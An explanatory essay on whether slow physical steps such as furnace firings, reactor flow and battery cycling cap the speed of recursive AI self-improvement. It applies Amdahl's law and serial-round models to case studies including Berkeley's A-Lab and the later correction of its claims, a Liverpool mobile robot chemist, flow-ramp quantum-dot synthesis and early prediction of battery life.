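# Physical experiments as a limit on how fast AI can improve itself

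## How one slow step limits a whole research loop

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research. The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Part of the process is already under way. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them.

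Usage of the term varies. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) applies it to everything from people doing nearly all the research with some help from AI to AI doing all of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it to mean a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. The broader sense suits a question about speed, since a slow step delays the work whether people or AI are doing the thinking. Better AI makes it quicker to write code, plan an experiment or read a result, but it doesn't obviously shorten the wait for a training run to finish, a factory to deliver chips or a patient to respond to a drug.

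### The research loop

In experimental research, someone chooses an experiment, makes the sample or runs the program, measures the outcome, analyses it, and uses the result to choose the next experiment. Chemists call this the design–make–test–analyse cycle, and a typical cycle takes months to years, according to Seifrid, Pollice and colleagues (2022) in *Autonomous Chemical Experiments*. Ordinary research produces a material or a piece of knowledge, and the researcher thinks about as fast on the fiftieth cycle as on the first. In recursive self-improvement, the cycle would produce a better researcher, so each cycle could speed up the choosing and analysing in the next.

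Four terms describe the speed of a research loop. *Iteration time* is the time from choosing an experiment to having a result that can inform the next choice. A *serial round* is one pass through the loop that cannot start until the previous pass has produced a result. *Throughput* is the number of experiments that finish per unit of time. The *floor* is the shortest iteration time that a given measurement method would allow if all thinking and handling took no time.

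A chemist looking for a better ceramic might spend six days thinking and handling materials, then four days with the sample in a furnace. With one furnace, she gets one result every ten days. With a thousand furnaces and enough assistants to fill them, she gets a thousand results every ten days. Her throughput rises to an average of a hundred experiments a day, but each iteration still takes ten days. She could start another thousand experiments on day two, but she would have to choose them without knowing the results of the first thousand, so they would only enlarge the first round. Computer engineers draw the same distinction between throughput and latency, the time it takes to finish any one job.

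One real campaign shows the tradeoff between speed and learning. Seifrid and colleagues describe an automated platform at the drug company Merck that ran 192 chemical reactions in four days, in batches of eight. An algorithm chose each batch using the results of the previous ones. The campaign therefore took 24 serial rounds of roughly four hours each, with four times the throughput of the usual one-at-a-time approach. With more equipment, the chemists could have run all 192 reactions at once and finished much sooner, but they would have lost 23 chances to learn from results before choosing the next batch.

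AI research is limited in the same way. Phil Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, writes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that experiments have "serial depth", meaning that some of their computations must wait for earlier ones. More computers therefore allow more experiments to run at once but don't shorten any of them. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory trying to raise its own productivity. However many engineers join the team, the factory won't be twice as productive ten minutes later, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. An accurate enough simulator of the production line would speed this up by letting them test many changes in parallel. The minimum time therefore depends on the tools and methods available, and better tools can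 lower it.

### Amdahl's law

The standard way to work out what a slow step costs comes from computer design. In 1967 Gene Amdahl of IBM was arguing against the fashion for building computers out of many processors. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40 per cent of the instructions in typical jobs were data-management housekeeping, which seemed to have to run in sequence. A specialised machine might cut that by a factor of two, but hardly by three. Halving it leaves a fifth of the work in sequence, so even if everything else took no time the job could run only five times faster; cutting it to a third would allow about seven. Amdahl's paper contained no equations. The formula that now carries his name is:

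S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here S is the overall speedup (the old total time divided by the new), p is the share of the original time that the improvement affects (from 0 to 1), and s is the factor by which that share gets faster. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and S approaches its upper limit, 1/(1 − p). Hill and Marty (2017), in *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, give the example of a program that spends 75 per cent of its time in one function. Even if that function became infinitely fast, the program would run at most four times faster.

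For the chemist, p is 0.6, because six of the ten days go to thinking and handling. If an AI system and robots do that part 100 times faster, the six days become 0.06 days, or about an hour and a half. The loop then takes 4.06 days, which is about 2.5 times faster than before.

| Speedup of thinking and handling | Length of the loop | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 days | 1 |
| 2 times | 7 days | 1.43 |
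| 10 times | 4.6 days | 2.17 |
| 100 times | 4.06 days | 2.46 |
| 1,000 times | 4.006 days | 2.496 |
| unlimited | 4 days | 2.5 |

Increasing thinking speed from 10 times to 100 times saves about thirteen hours per loop, and going from 100 to 1,000 saves another 78 minutes. No gain in thinking speed can push the overall speedup past 2.5 times.

Several writers have applied this arithmetic to AI. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, which is sceptical of explosive AI progress, argues that if many stubborn bottlenecks remain, a hundredfold speedup in the parts AI can do would bring only a small speedup overall. That depends heavily on p: the overall speedup is about 2.5 times when p is 0.6, but about 50 times when p is 0.99. We therefore need evidence of how much of the time goes to steps AI cannot speed up before we can claim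 that Amdahl's law will greatly limit AI progress.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the job is fixed. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted work, contrasts it with Gustafson's law (1988), under which people with more processors take on bigger problems in the same time instead of finishing the old ones sooner. A chemist with a hundred times more thinking per firing might plan each firing so well that she needs fewer of them. The slow part of the job can also become faster. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025), Karthik Duraisamy uses Amdahl's law to bound the speed of science, but concedes that the analysis is simplistic because it holds the bottlenecks fixed. Amdahl himself noted that designers of sequential computers had overcome one obstacle after another, and they continued to do so for nearly forty years. In the mid-2000s, technological limits slowed the improvement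 of single processors. Hill and Marty estimate that those of 2017 were about 20 times slower than they would have been if the old rate of doubling had continued after 2003.

### Rounds, thinking time and physical time

Most projects need more than one pass through the loop. Total project time is the number of serial rounds multiplied by the length of each:

T = N × (h/s + m)

T is the total time, N the number of serial rounds, h the thinking and handling time per round at the old speed, s the speedup of that part, and m the physical time per round. If the chemist needs 20 rounds, her project takes 200 days at the old speed and 81.2 days once thinking and handling go 100 times faster. Furnace time takes up 80 of the 81.2 days, so raising s further would save her almost nothing. To finish much sooner, she has to reduce N or m.

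She can shorten the project by reducing the number of rounds, usually with a better method of choosing experiments. With 10 rounds instead of 20, the project takes 40.6 days. Seifrid and colleagues report that in one search for a more stable solar-cell blend, the planning software found the best composition after trying 7 per cent of the candidates that a full grid search would have covered.

She can shorten the measurement, or whatever other physical step takes up the time. If a one-day firing answers the same question as a four-day one, 20 rounds take 21.2 days. Often this means using a *proxy measurement*, a quick or cheap measurement that predicts the result of a slow or costly one. A proxy helps only as far as its predictions hold, because optimising a bad one quickly leads the project to the wrong material.

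She can also run more experiments in parallel each round. With ten furnaces, each round still takes 4.06 days, but if ten results at a time teach her enough to finish in eight rounds, the project takes about 32 days. How much this helps depends on how useful the extra experiments are. Trammell points out that two teams doing the same research produce hardly more than one, since a second copy of an idea is nearly worthless. Trammell also notes that splitting work into different useful pieces and combining the results is itself a technology that someone has to develop. Some problems divide well, but in others nobody knows what to try in the second round until they have the results of the first.

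In AI research, more thinking might also replace some experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, and estimates of it for AI research conflict.

### When the loop improves the researcher

Under recursive self-improvement, s rises with each pass through the loop, and m determines how much those gains matter. Ord calls the time to go once around the feedback loop the *generation time*, and illustrates its importance with a toy model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI systems do the research needed to double computer speed, and run on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so the model passes through infinitely many doublings by the end of year four.

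If faster computers cannot shorten three months of each doubling, only the other 21 months of the first doubling shrink in later ones. The first three doublings then take about 3.8 years, and at the end of year four speed has risen eightfold instead of infinitely. After that, the time per doubling approaches three months, which is a sixteenfold gain per year, so a fixed minimum of this kind still allows progress far faster than today's.

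Ord proves that if the generation time never falls below some positive minimum, capability cannot become infinite in finite time, however much each pass adds. If each pass multiplies capability by a constant factor, growth eventually becomes exponential, at a rate limited by that minimum. If the factor itself keeps rising, growth can still be faster than exponential. Mikhail Burtsev (2026) derives a similar limit from a different model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. The model's reproduction number, R, is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When R is above 1, a small gain in capability grows from one development cycle to the next. Raising research throughput speeds up this growth, but only up to a rate of ln(R)/τ, where τ is the delay before an improvement leads to a better research system. If R is 2 and the delay is six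 months, a gain can at most double every six months, no matter how many experiments are run.

Both results leave open how long the delay is. Ord thinks it ranges from seconds, for rewriting the software around a model, to decades, for a new way of making chips. He expects the quickest loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion is possible, but they list time-intensive processes among four frictions that could slow one, and say that direct evidence on how much they matter is lacking.

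### Self-driving laboratories as evidence

Some less direct evidence comes from chemistry and biology. In a *self-driving laboratory*, an algorithm chooses each experiment and machines carry it out, with little or no human action inside the loop. King (2026) explains in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that laboratory automation becomes a self-driving laboratory only when choosing and interpreting experiments also happen inside a closed loop. King traces the design to Eve, a robot for early-stage drug discovery that he helped build in the 2010s.

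These laboratories are informative because their builders have already automated much of the thinking and handling. In the formula, h/s has become small, so most of the remaining time is m. For example, the system that Seifrid and colleagues built to make molecules for organic lasers joins building blocks one after another, and each joining reaction takes 16 hours at 65 °C. A molecule that needs four such steps spends 64 hours in the reactor, because each step must wait for the previous one to finish. The reactor holds 48 vials, so up to 48 reactions can run at once, but each still takes 16 hours. Living material also sets limits. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025), a review, notes that self-driving laboratories plan their experiments around limits such as the maximum growth rate of cells, and do not change them.

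Some of the leftover time could be cut. Robots still struggle with jobs that people find easy, such as dispensing powders and separating mixtures, and the total time doesn't show whether a delay came from a clumsy robot arm or a slow reaction. The 16 hours also depend on the recipe a chemist chose, and another recipe might need less. For each laboratory, we therefore need to ask where the remaining time goes, which part of it better machines would not remove, and what the builders did to get round it. The A-Lab, where robots spent seventeen days making new inorganic materials, is the first case. The same questions then apply to training runs, chip production and real-world tests, where the minimum times may well differ in length and in how hard they are to reduce.

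A laboratory is only an analogy for AI research. The equivalent of a ceramics furnace is usually a computer cluster, and faster chips or a smaller experiment can shorten the run. Even if furnace time makes up 98 per cent of a ceramics project, the corresponding figure for an AI company has to come from the company's own records.

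## A-Lab: seventeen days of automated synthesis

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in the United States. It makes inorganic powders, a class that includes ceramics and many battery materials. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes a 17-day run in which, according to the corrected figures, the A-Lab performed 353 experiments and made 36 of 57 target compounds. The version *Nature* first published reported 41 of 58 and presented the products as new materials, and other chemists soon disputed both claims.

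The lab uses solid-state synthesis. Robots mix powders and heat them until atoms move between grains and form a new crystal. Atoms move slowly through solids, so a conventional synthesis typically takes several days of heating with repeated grinding, according to *How to accelerate the inorganic materials synthesis* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025). The A-Lab holds its samples at full temperature for four hours.

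### From a target to the next recipe

The researchers took their targets from the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystal structures. They kept compounds that the database listed as theoretical and whose calculated energy lay within 10 meV per atom of the most stable arrangement of the same elements (a meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt). They then removed compounds containing rare, toxic or radioactive elements, along with any whose composition appeared in two large collections of published work. That left 432 candidates, of which 146 would survive in air. From these, they chose the 57 whose starting powders were easy to get.

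For each target, a model trained on 33,343 published procedures proposes up to five combinations of starting powders, based on similar known compounds. A second model predicts the temperature for each combination, and the lab averages these predictions so that all the target's recipes can share a furnace.

One robot arm weighs and mixes the powders, and a second loads them into one of four furnaces, up to eight samples at a time. After firing and cooling, a third arm takes each sample to be ground and then puts it in an X-ray diffractometer. Crystals scatter X-rays at angles that depend on the spacing of their atoms, so the pattern can be used to identify them. Software compares it with the patterns of known and predicted structures and estimates how much of the powder is the target. The synthesis counts as a success if the target makes up more than half of the powder. If it doesn't, an active-learning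 program that records which ingredients react with each other chooses the next recipe.

The calcium iron phosphate CaFe₂P₂O₉ took five serial rounds. The lab tried four recipes at 1,100 °C and got glassy samples. It then tried the same four at 800 °C, two new combinations at 800 °C, two at 900 °C, and one at 1,000 °C, which gave a yield of 75 per cent. Thirty of the 36 successes needed no such sequence because they came from the literature-based recipes, which could run side by side. The active-learning program found the other six.

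### A time budget for one batch

Szymanski and colleagues give times for some steps and heating rates for others, which is enough to estimate roughly how long the process takes. The table below assumes a furnace that starts at 25 °C and runs at 900 °C, and a mixer and diffractometer that take one sample at a time. The furnaces cool by themselves, and the methods section gives no cooling time, so the estimate uses 2 °C a minute, the rate they record for one sample in their supplement.

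| Step | One sample | Batch of eight | What sets the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing with ethanol | 9 min | 72 min | handling |
| Heating to 300 °C at 2 °C a minute | 2 h 18 min | 2 h 18 min | chemistry of phosphates |
| Heating to 900 °C at 15 °C a minute | 40 min | 40 min | furnace settings |
| Holding at 900 °C | 4 h | 4 h | reaction speed |
| Cooling to 100 °C (estimate) | 6 h 40 min | 6 h 40 min | furnace |
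| Cooling to room temperature | 10 min | 10 min | heat loss |
| X-ray scan | 8 min | 64 min | measurement |
| Total | about 14 h | about 16 h | |

Weighing, drying and grinding take additional time. Burger, Maffettone and colleagues (2020) report in *A mobile robotic chemist* that the same make of powder dispenser takes half a minute to three minutes per sample. At that rate for each powder, dispensing four powders for each of eight samples would take about 15 to 90 minutes.

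The furnace accounts for nearly 14 of the 16 hours. If robots could mix and scan every sample instantly, the batch would finish only 1.16 times faster. If the missing steps add two hours, all of it handling, the maximum speedup rises to about 1.3 times. A batch of eight takes only two hours longer than a single sample, but the five rounds for calcium iron phosphate needed about 70 hours in the furnace even if no sample had to queue.

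Some of the furnace time is optional. The slow climb to 300 °C gives phosphate ingredients time to react before they evaporate, so a batch without phosphates could heat at the faster rate from the start and save two hours. Cooling time depends mainly on the furnace. Chemists who made some of the same compounds decades earlier took them out hot and cooled them quickly, although fast cooling can change which structure remains. The four-hour hold, the step most directly tied to the reaction, is already far shorter than usual.

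The furnaces probably didn't limit throughput. At eight samples per load, the 353 experiments would take 45 loads, so each furnace would start a new load about every 36 hours, or about every 23 hours at five samples per load. Both intervals are hours longer than a 14-hour firing. The diffractometer needed only 47 of the 408 hours to scan every sample. Better scheduling could therefore have allowed more experiments in the same 17 days.

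### When four hours is too short

Seventeen targets never formed. Szymanski and colleagues attributed 11 of these failures to slow reaction kinetics, meaning that the reaction was progressing towards the target but had not produced it by the time the furnace cooled. Starting powders usually form intermediate compounds first, which must then react to form the target. If the intermediates are almost as stable as the target, the last step releases little energy and can be very slow. In all 11 cases, at least one step released less than 50 meV per atom.

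The usual remedies are more heat, more time, or grinding the sample again to bring fresh surfaces into contact. The A-Lab's program could not schedule any of these, so people tried them afterwards. They heated six of the failed targets to higher temperatures and made one. They reground and reheated the other five and made one more. These two successes would raise the success rate from 63 to 67 per cent. The other nine still failed, so a somewhat longer firing does not work in general, and this run does not show how long they would have needed.

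A better route can also make the same four hours enough. For calcium iron phosphate, the first recipes passed through two phosphates that left only 8 meV per atom to drive the final step. The successful recipe passed through a different intermediate that left 77 meV per atom. The program found this faster reaction by analyzing the failed recipes, so better reasoning shortened the physical step, but only after the program had run those recipes.

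### Checking the products

The original claim of 41 new materials was based on an eight-minute scan and an automated version of Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a proposed crystal structure until its calculated X-ray pattern matches the measured one. Soon after publication, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, publicly objected to the quality of the fits. He and Leslie Schoop of Princeton then led a full re-examination. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

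They found at least one serious error in 35 of the 36 products that the original paper classed as full successes. Half had very poor fits to the X-ray data, and three were compounds already listed in the standard crystal database. The most common problem, in 24 of the 36, involved compositional disorder. In a crystal containing magnesium and nickel, for example, the two metals may occupy separate, regular positions or share the same positions at random. The Materials Project holds only ordered structures, so a known disordered compound can appear there as an ordered one that looks new. If the lab makes the disordered compound, its X-ray pattern may be nearly the same as that of the ordered one. Five of the A-Lab's products are related to Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

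Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from published graphs, and they do not call their fits definitive. Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the A-Lab team, had answered Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023 with additional data. According to Chemistry World (2024), he maintained that the lab had made the compounds but accepted that a person could refine the patterns better. He wrote that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do without that help.

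In 2026, more than two years after the 17-day run appeared in print, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published a formal *Author Correction*. They report that they re-analysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 claimed successes, with four inconclusive. Reviewers checked the re-analysis. The team removed one further compound because it had been in the software's training data by mistake. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

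The count makes the correction look more conclusive than it is, because the corrected paper accepts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. Leeman and colleagues would call many of those products known materials. Their list even includes the two compounds obtained only after people intervened by hand, one as a long-studied mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides and the other as already reported. A recent review, *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), treats the run as good evidence for automated synthesis and defers to the correction on the products' identity and novelty. That seems right, since the robots did make powders at the reported pace but the software identified them too hastily.

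An X-ray scan is a proxy measurement for a crystal's structure and composition, and part of the trouble was how the software interpreted it. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), a later attempt to make 34 predicted compounds, points out that researchers must fit both an ordered and a disordered model to choose between them. Better software could do that in little extra time. In other cases, the scan doesn't provide enough information. Tin and antimony, for example, scatter X-rays almost equally, so even a perfect analyst could hardly tell from an ordinary scan whether they are ordered. Such cases need another instrument, which adds time to each iteration. Skipping the check can do more harm, because the A-Lab stops working on a target once its estimate of the yield passes 50 per cent, even if that estimate is wrong.

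### Saving labour and saving time

Burger and colleagues at the University of Liverpool instead put a robot arm on a wheeled base and had it carry samples between ordinary instruments to look for mixtures that use light to produce hydrogen from water. In eight days, the robot ran 688 experiments and found mixtures six times as active as the first ones. It worked for 172 of the 192 hours, according to the university's *Experiment too big?*.

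The robot handled samples in batches of 16. Dispensing the ingredients and exposing them to light took 184 minutes per batch, and measuring the hydrogen by gas chromatography took another 232. The robot prepared later batches while the chromatograph worked, so a batch finished every 232 minutes, or about 6.2 a day instead of the roughly 3.5 possible without the overlap. But each batch still took at least 416 minutes from preparation to results, so the algorithm had to choose some batches before it had the results of the previous ones.

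Samples were already waiting for the chromatograph, so a second chromatograph would have raised output, but a faster robot arm would not have. Splitting each batch between two chromatographs would have cut the analysis to 116 minutes. The longest wait in this laboratory came from a shortage of equipment. The chemical step, exposure to light, took an hour in the calibration runs.

Burger and colleagues also compared three ways of doing 1,000 such experiments. The last calendar figure follows from their rate of 6.2 batches a day.

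| Method | Researcher's time | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, two a day | 500 days | 700 days |
| Semi-automated, 100 a day | 5 days | 12 days |
| Mobile robot | half a day | about 10 days |

They describe the robot as 500 to 1,000 times faster than manual work, but that counts only the researcher's time. In calendar time, it is about 70 times faster. Compared with the semi-automated method, the robot cuts labour by nine tenths but calendar time by only about a sixth. They note that a person carrying samples between the stations could in principle keep up with the robot by working around the clock for eight days. The robot also has the advantage of smaller batches. It runs 1,000 experiments in about 62 rounds, compared with ten for the semi-automated method, so results can guide later experiments much more often.

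Automation can also make a single experiment slower. In *Establishing and testing a robot-based platform to enable the automated production of nanoparticles*, Dembski, Schwarz and colleagues (2023) gave a two-armed robot the same recipe for silica particles that three technicians followed by hand. The particles grew for two hours in either case, but the automated synthesis took about 80 minutes longer because the robot and its devices needed time to get ready. Automation cut human working time by about 44 per cent, to an average of 22 minutes, compared with 34 to 66 minutes by hand. The robot's batches were also more uniform, which matters for this product, and it could work through the night. These gains would help a laboratory short of technicians, but a researcher who needs one result before planning the next experiment would wait over an hour longer each time.

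### Downtime and human help

The seventeen-day run also overstates the A-Lab's normal pace. Over a year and a half the lab processed 2,455 samples, an average of about 4.5 a day, against 21 a day during the published run. Its supplement reports an average exception rate of 3.9 per cent. Mechanical faults, such as an arm failing to pick something up, made up 89 per cent of the exceptions, and broken crucibles destroyed about one sample in 200. A fault pauses the task until a person intervenes, but the other stations keep running. People also load the powders and clean the X-ray sample holders. A fault rate of a few per cent cannot by itself explain a nearly fivefold difference in pace, so the lab must have spent much of the year and a half idle, under development or running below capacity.

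The Liverpool records are more detailed. During 50 days of experiments in spring 2019, the robot spent 16 days handling samples, 17 idle, and 16.5 charging or waiting at its charger. It was in error 4.5 per cent of the time. The robot had to wait for a slow chromatograph, so its idle days don't measure waste. By July, better engineering had reduced errors to one per 200 samples, and an operator watching by camera could clear many of them from home. Building the whole workflow took about two years, ChemistryViews reports, although other laboratories could copy it faster.

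All three are early systems, and AI has since taken over more of the judgement. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, November 2026) describes a Toronto laboratory where an AI agent chose the order of measurements, ran them on a real instrument and interpreted the results. The task was to find which of six oxidants best turns a simple compound into a dye, using 28 small reactions on one plate. The agent worked for up to 8 hours 27 minutes without a message from a researcher. In that time it submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results, about one result every 32 minutes.

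Two of the 28 reactions gave no usable data, apparently because the sample never reached the instrument, and the agent flagged both. People kept control of the agent's limits. In the first 52 minutes, the software refused 12 of its requests, and a researcher raised the number of permitted measurements from 20 to 30. Three chemists also reviewed the agent's identification of the dye, and the team made a pure sample by a published method to confirm the identification.

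## Shortening the wait: flow reactors and battery tests

The A-Lab's samples spent most of their time in the furnace, and faster robots could not shorten that step. Two other research groups shortened similar waits by changing the measurement. At North Carolina State University, Milad Abolhasani's group stopped waiting for a chemical reactor to settle before taking readings. A team from Stanford, MIT and the Toyota Research Institute predicted how long batteries would last instead of running them until they failed.

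### Taking readings while the flow changes

Abolhasani's group makes quantum dots, tiny crystals whose size determines the colour they glow. Pumps push the ingredients through a heated steel tube less than a millimetre wide, where crystals of cadmium selenide grow, and a sensor beyond the end of the tube measures the light they absorb and emit. The longer the liquid stays in the tube, the larger the crystals grow. This *residence time* equals the tube's volume divided by the flow rate, so the pumps control it.

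When the pumps change speed, the tube still holds liquid that entered at the old speed. Chemists usually wait until fresh liquid has filled the tube several times and the readings stop changing, which they call a steady state. Abolhasani says in AIChE's *Speeding Up “Self-Driving” Labs* (2025) that a ten-minute reaction means waiting 20 to 30 minutes for one measurement. The wait can be as long as an hour, according to Nanowerk's *Researchers hit 'fast forward' on materials discovery with self-driving labs* (2025), a reprint of the university's press release. The sensor could take readings during the wait, but nobody would know which conditions they belonged to.

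The group's solution was to change the flow rate steadily and calculate afterwards how long each bit of liquid had spent in the tube. Alsaiari (2025), in *Intelligent Flow Chemistry*, a thesis from the group, describes the procedure. The pumps first hold the residence time at one minute until the flow settles. They then slow down gradually, so that the residence time they would give in steady flow rises by 0.6 minutes every minute. Ten minutes into this ramp, the pumps are at the seven-minute setting. But the liquid now reaching the sensor entered when they were running faster, so it spent less than seven minutes in the tube. Its actual residence time is:

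τ = (1 − e^(−α)) × e^(−αV_d/V_r) × (t + τ₀/α)

Here t is the time since the ramp began, τ₀ is the starting residence time (one minute), and α is the slope of the ramp (0.6). V_r is the volume of the reactor, and V_d is the volume of the pipe between the reactor and the sensor, about a fifth as large. At ten minutes, τ is 4.65 minutes, so the reading should match one from a steady flow with that residence time. In 20 minutes, the ramp covers every residence time from 1 to about 8.5 minutes.

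The calculation works only if liquid that enters the tube at different times stays separate, because a mixture has no single residence time. The group therefore coiled the tube and added right-angle bends, which stir the liquid across the tube but hardly along it. They checked this by suddenly changing the concentration of a dye and measuring how sharp the change still was when it reached the sensor.

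*Flow-driven data intensification to accelerate autonomous inorganic materials discovery* (2025) also compares 21 ramp readings with separate steady-state experiments. The wavelengths typically differed by 4.1 nanometres, while repeats of the same steady-state experiment varied by about 1.2. The ramp gave the longer wavelength in 17 of the 21 pairs, so part of the error looks systematic, and a correction might remove that part. An error of 4 nanometres matters little in a first map of colours from 514 to 613 nanometres, but it would matter to someone who needed an exact shade.

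### Ten times more data from the same reaction

The group's first dataset came from 15 ramps, each with a different combination of temperatures and ingredients. Each ramp took 24 minutes, including the initial settling, so the whole set took six hours. The dataset contains 234 points, one for every half-minute of residence time. The group calculated that measuring them one at a time in steady flow would take 4,414 minutes (about three days), or 12.3 times as long, and would use 15.6 times as much liquid.

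The size of this gain depends on how finely the ramp is divided. With one point per minute of residence time, the ramps would be only about six times faster than steady flow. The sensor recorded about 13,700 readings per ramp, but neighbouring readings are nearly identical, so counting each one as a point would greatly exaggerate the gain. All the points on a ramp also share the same temperatures and ingredient ratios, so the 234 points cover only 15 combinations of those settings.

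The ramp raises throughput about tenfold but shortens iteration time only modestly, because crystals that need 8.5 minutes to grow still spend 8.5 minutes in the tube. Steady flow would give a result for those crystals after 34 minutes, and the ramp gives it after about 24, which is 1.4 times faster. A one-minute condition takes four minutes either way.

The group then trained a model on the ramp data and searched for the best way to make dots of four colours. For each colour, an algorithm chose ten more experiments, one after another, run in steady flow. The control program typically waits 3.5 residence times plus five minutes to collect a sample. At those settings, the ten experiments for 540 nanometres would need about 73 minutes of waiting. The ten for 600 nanometres, where the crystals grow for nearly ten minutes, would need about six and a half hours, which is longer than all 15 ramps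 took.

According to NC State University (2025), the system identified the best candidates on its first try after training. The first attempts came within 5 nanometres of each target colour, but a good quantum dot also emits a narrow band of colours, and later attempts narrowed that band. For the 540-nanometre target, its width fell from 41 to 31 nanometres by the eighth experiment. The ramp data probably reduced the number of rounds the search needed, but did not shorten each round. Alsaiari suggests using ramps in the search as well. Ramping the temperature would be harder, because the reactor heats unevenly along its length.

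### Predicting a battery's life from its first cycles

A battery's *cycle life* is the number of times it can charge and discharge before its capacity falls below 80 per cent of its rated value. Measuring it in full can take months or even years, according to *Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* (2025). In *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning*, Attia, Grover and colleagues (2020) charged small commercial cells to 80 per cent in ten minutes, instead of the 17 minutes the manufacturer had designed them for. Even at this speed, wearing out a cell took about 40 days, because each cycle lasted roughly an hour and each cell lasted roughly 900 cycles.

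The team wanted to know which ten-minute charging protocol did the least damage. Each protocol had four stages with different currents. They could choose the first three currents, and the ten-minute limit then fixed the fourth. This gave 224 protocols. Their testing machine held 48 cells at a time, so testing every protocol three times would have taken 14 batches of 40 days each, or 560 days.

The researchers shortened the tests by stopping each one after 100 cycles, or about four days, and predicting how much longer the cell would last. Capacity alone is a poor guide at that stage, because it falls slowly for most of a cell's life and then drops quickly. Voltage is more informative. During each discharge, the machine records how much charge the cell has delivered by the time it reaches each voltage. The researchers subtracted the values for cycle 10 from those for cycle 100. The more the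 difference varied from one voltage to another, the sooner the cell was likely to fail.

Their model combines five measurements, three of which come from this difference:

log₁₀(cycle life) = constant + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Each x is a measurement, scaled by how much it varies among the training cells, and each w is that measurement's weight. The variance of the voltage difference has by far the largest weight. A cell that is one standard deviation above average on this measure, and average on the others, has a predicted life about 28 per cent shorter than a cell that is average on all of them.

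The team fitted the weights to data from 41 cells already run to failure. The typical error was 80 cycles (10.2 per cent) in cross-validation, which tests the model on training cells held out from each fit, and 122 cycles (12.6 per cent) on a separate test set. Attia and colleagues also tried two methods that machine-learning researchers had developed to stop unpromising training runs early. Both methods extend a curve from its early part. On one set of test cells, the better of the two was off by 190 cycles, compared with 86 for a similar model that used voltage.

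### Choosing the next protocols

The team used Bayesian optimisation to decide what to test. After a random first round of 48 protocols, the algorithm estimated an average lifetime, μ, and an uncertainty, σ, for every protocol. A result for one protocol also changed the estimates for others with similar currents, so the algorithm could assess protocols that it had never tested. For the next round, it chose the 48 protocols with the highest values of:

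μ + βσ

The number β sets how much uncertainty counts in a protocol's favour. It started at 5 and halved every round. Suppose protocol A has an estimated life of 1,000 cycles with an uncertainty of 50, and protocol B has 900 with an uncertainty of 150. When β is 2.5, A scores 1,125 and B scores 1,275, so the algorithm ranks B higher, since B might turn out to last much longer. When β has fallen to 0.625, A scores 1,031 and B scores 994, so A ranks higher. The algorithm therefore explores unfamiliar protocols at first and later concentrates on those with the longest estimated lives.

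The search took four rounds of four days each. They began on 28 August and on 2, 6 and 10 September 2018, so changing the cells between rounds added little delay. The algorithm never tested 117 of the 224 protocols, and it used two thirds of the cells on about a fifth of the 224.

To check the result, the researchers ran nine protocols to failure with five cells each. Cells charged with the three protocols that the search had ranked highest lasted 895 cycles on average, compared with 728 for four protocols adapted from earlier publications. The search had also ranked all nine in nearly the right order. Most published designs reduce the current as the battery fills, but the best protocols here kept it almost constant.

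### How much each method saved

The search took 16 days instead of 560, which is 35 times faster. The table shows the effects of shorter tests and fewer tests separately.

| Search | Loads of 48 cells | Days per load | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every protocol three times, to failure | 14 | 40 | 560 |
| Every protocol three times, 100 cycles | 14 | 4 | 56 |
| Every protocol once, 100 cycles | 5 | 4 | 20 |
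| Bayesian optimisation, 100 cycles | 4 | 4 | 16 |

Early prediction made the search ten times faster. Running four loads instead of 14 made it another 3.5 times faster, mostly because the search no longer tested every protocol three times. Compared with testing each protocol once, Bayesian optimisation saved only four days. Its main benefit was that it still repeated tests of the most promising protocols, which matters because supposedly identical cells can have quite different lifetimes.

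Attia and colleagues compared search methods by simulating searches among the nine protocols they had run to failure, testing one cell at a time. Random choice with full tests needed about 7,700 hours to find a good protocol, while early prediction with Bayesian optimisation needed 500 hours. At an hour per cycle, that is about ten full tests compared with five short ones, so shortening the tests cut the time by a factor of nearly eight and running fewer of them cut it by a factor of two. A search among only nine options leaves little room to gain from choosing tests well. In the team's simulations, Bayesian optimisation had its greatest advantage over random choice when resources were scarcest.

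The 16-day figure also excludes the slow tests that made the short ones possible. Testing the 41 training cells would occupy the machine for about 40 days, and testing the 45 cells in the final check would take about another 40. A laboratory starting from nothing would therefore need roughly 96 days, about a sixfold gain over 560 days. Later searches with similar cells could reuse the training data and come closer to the 35-fold gain.

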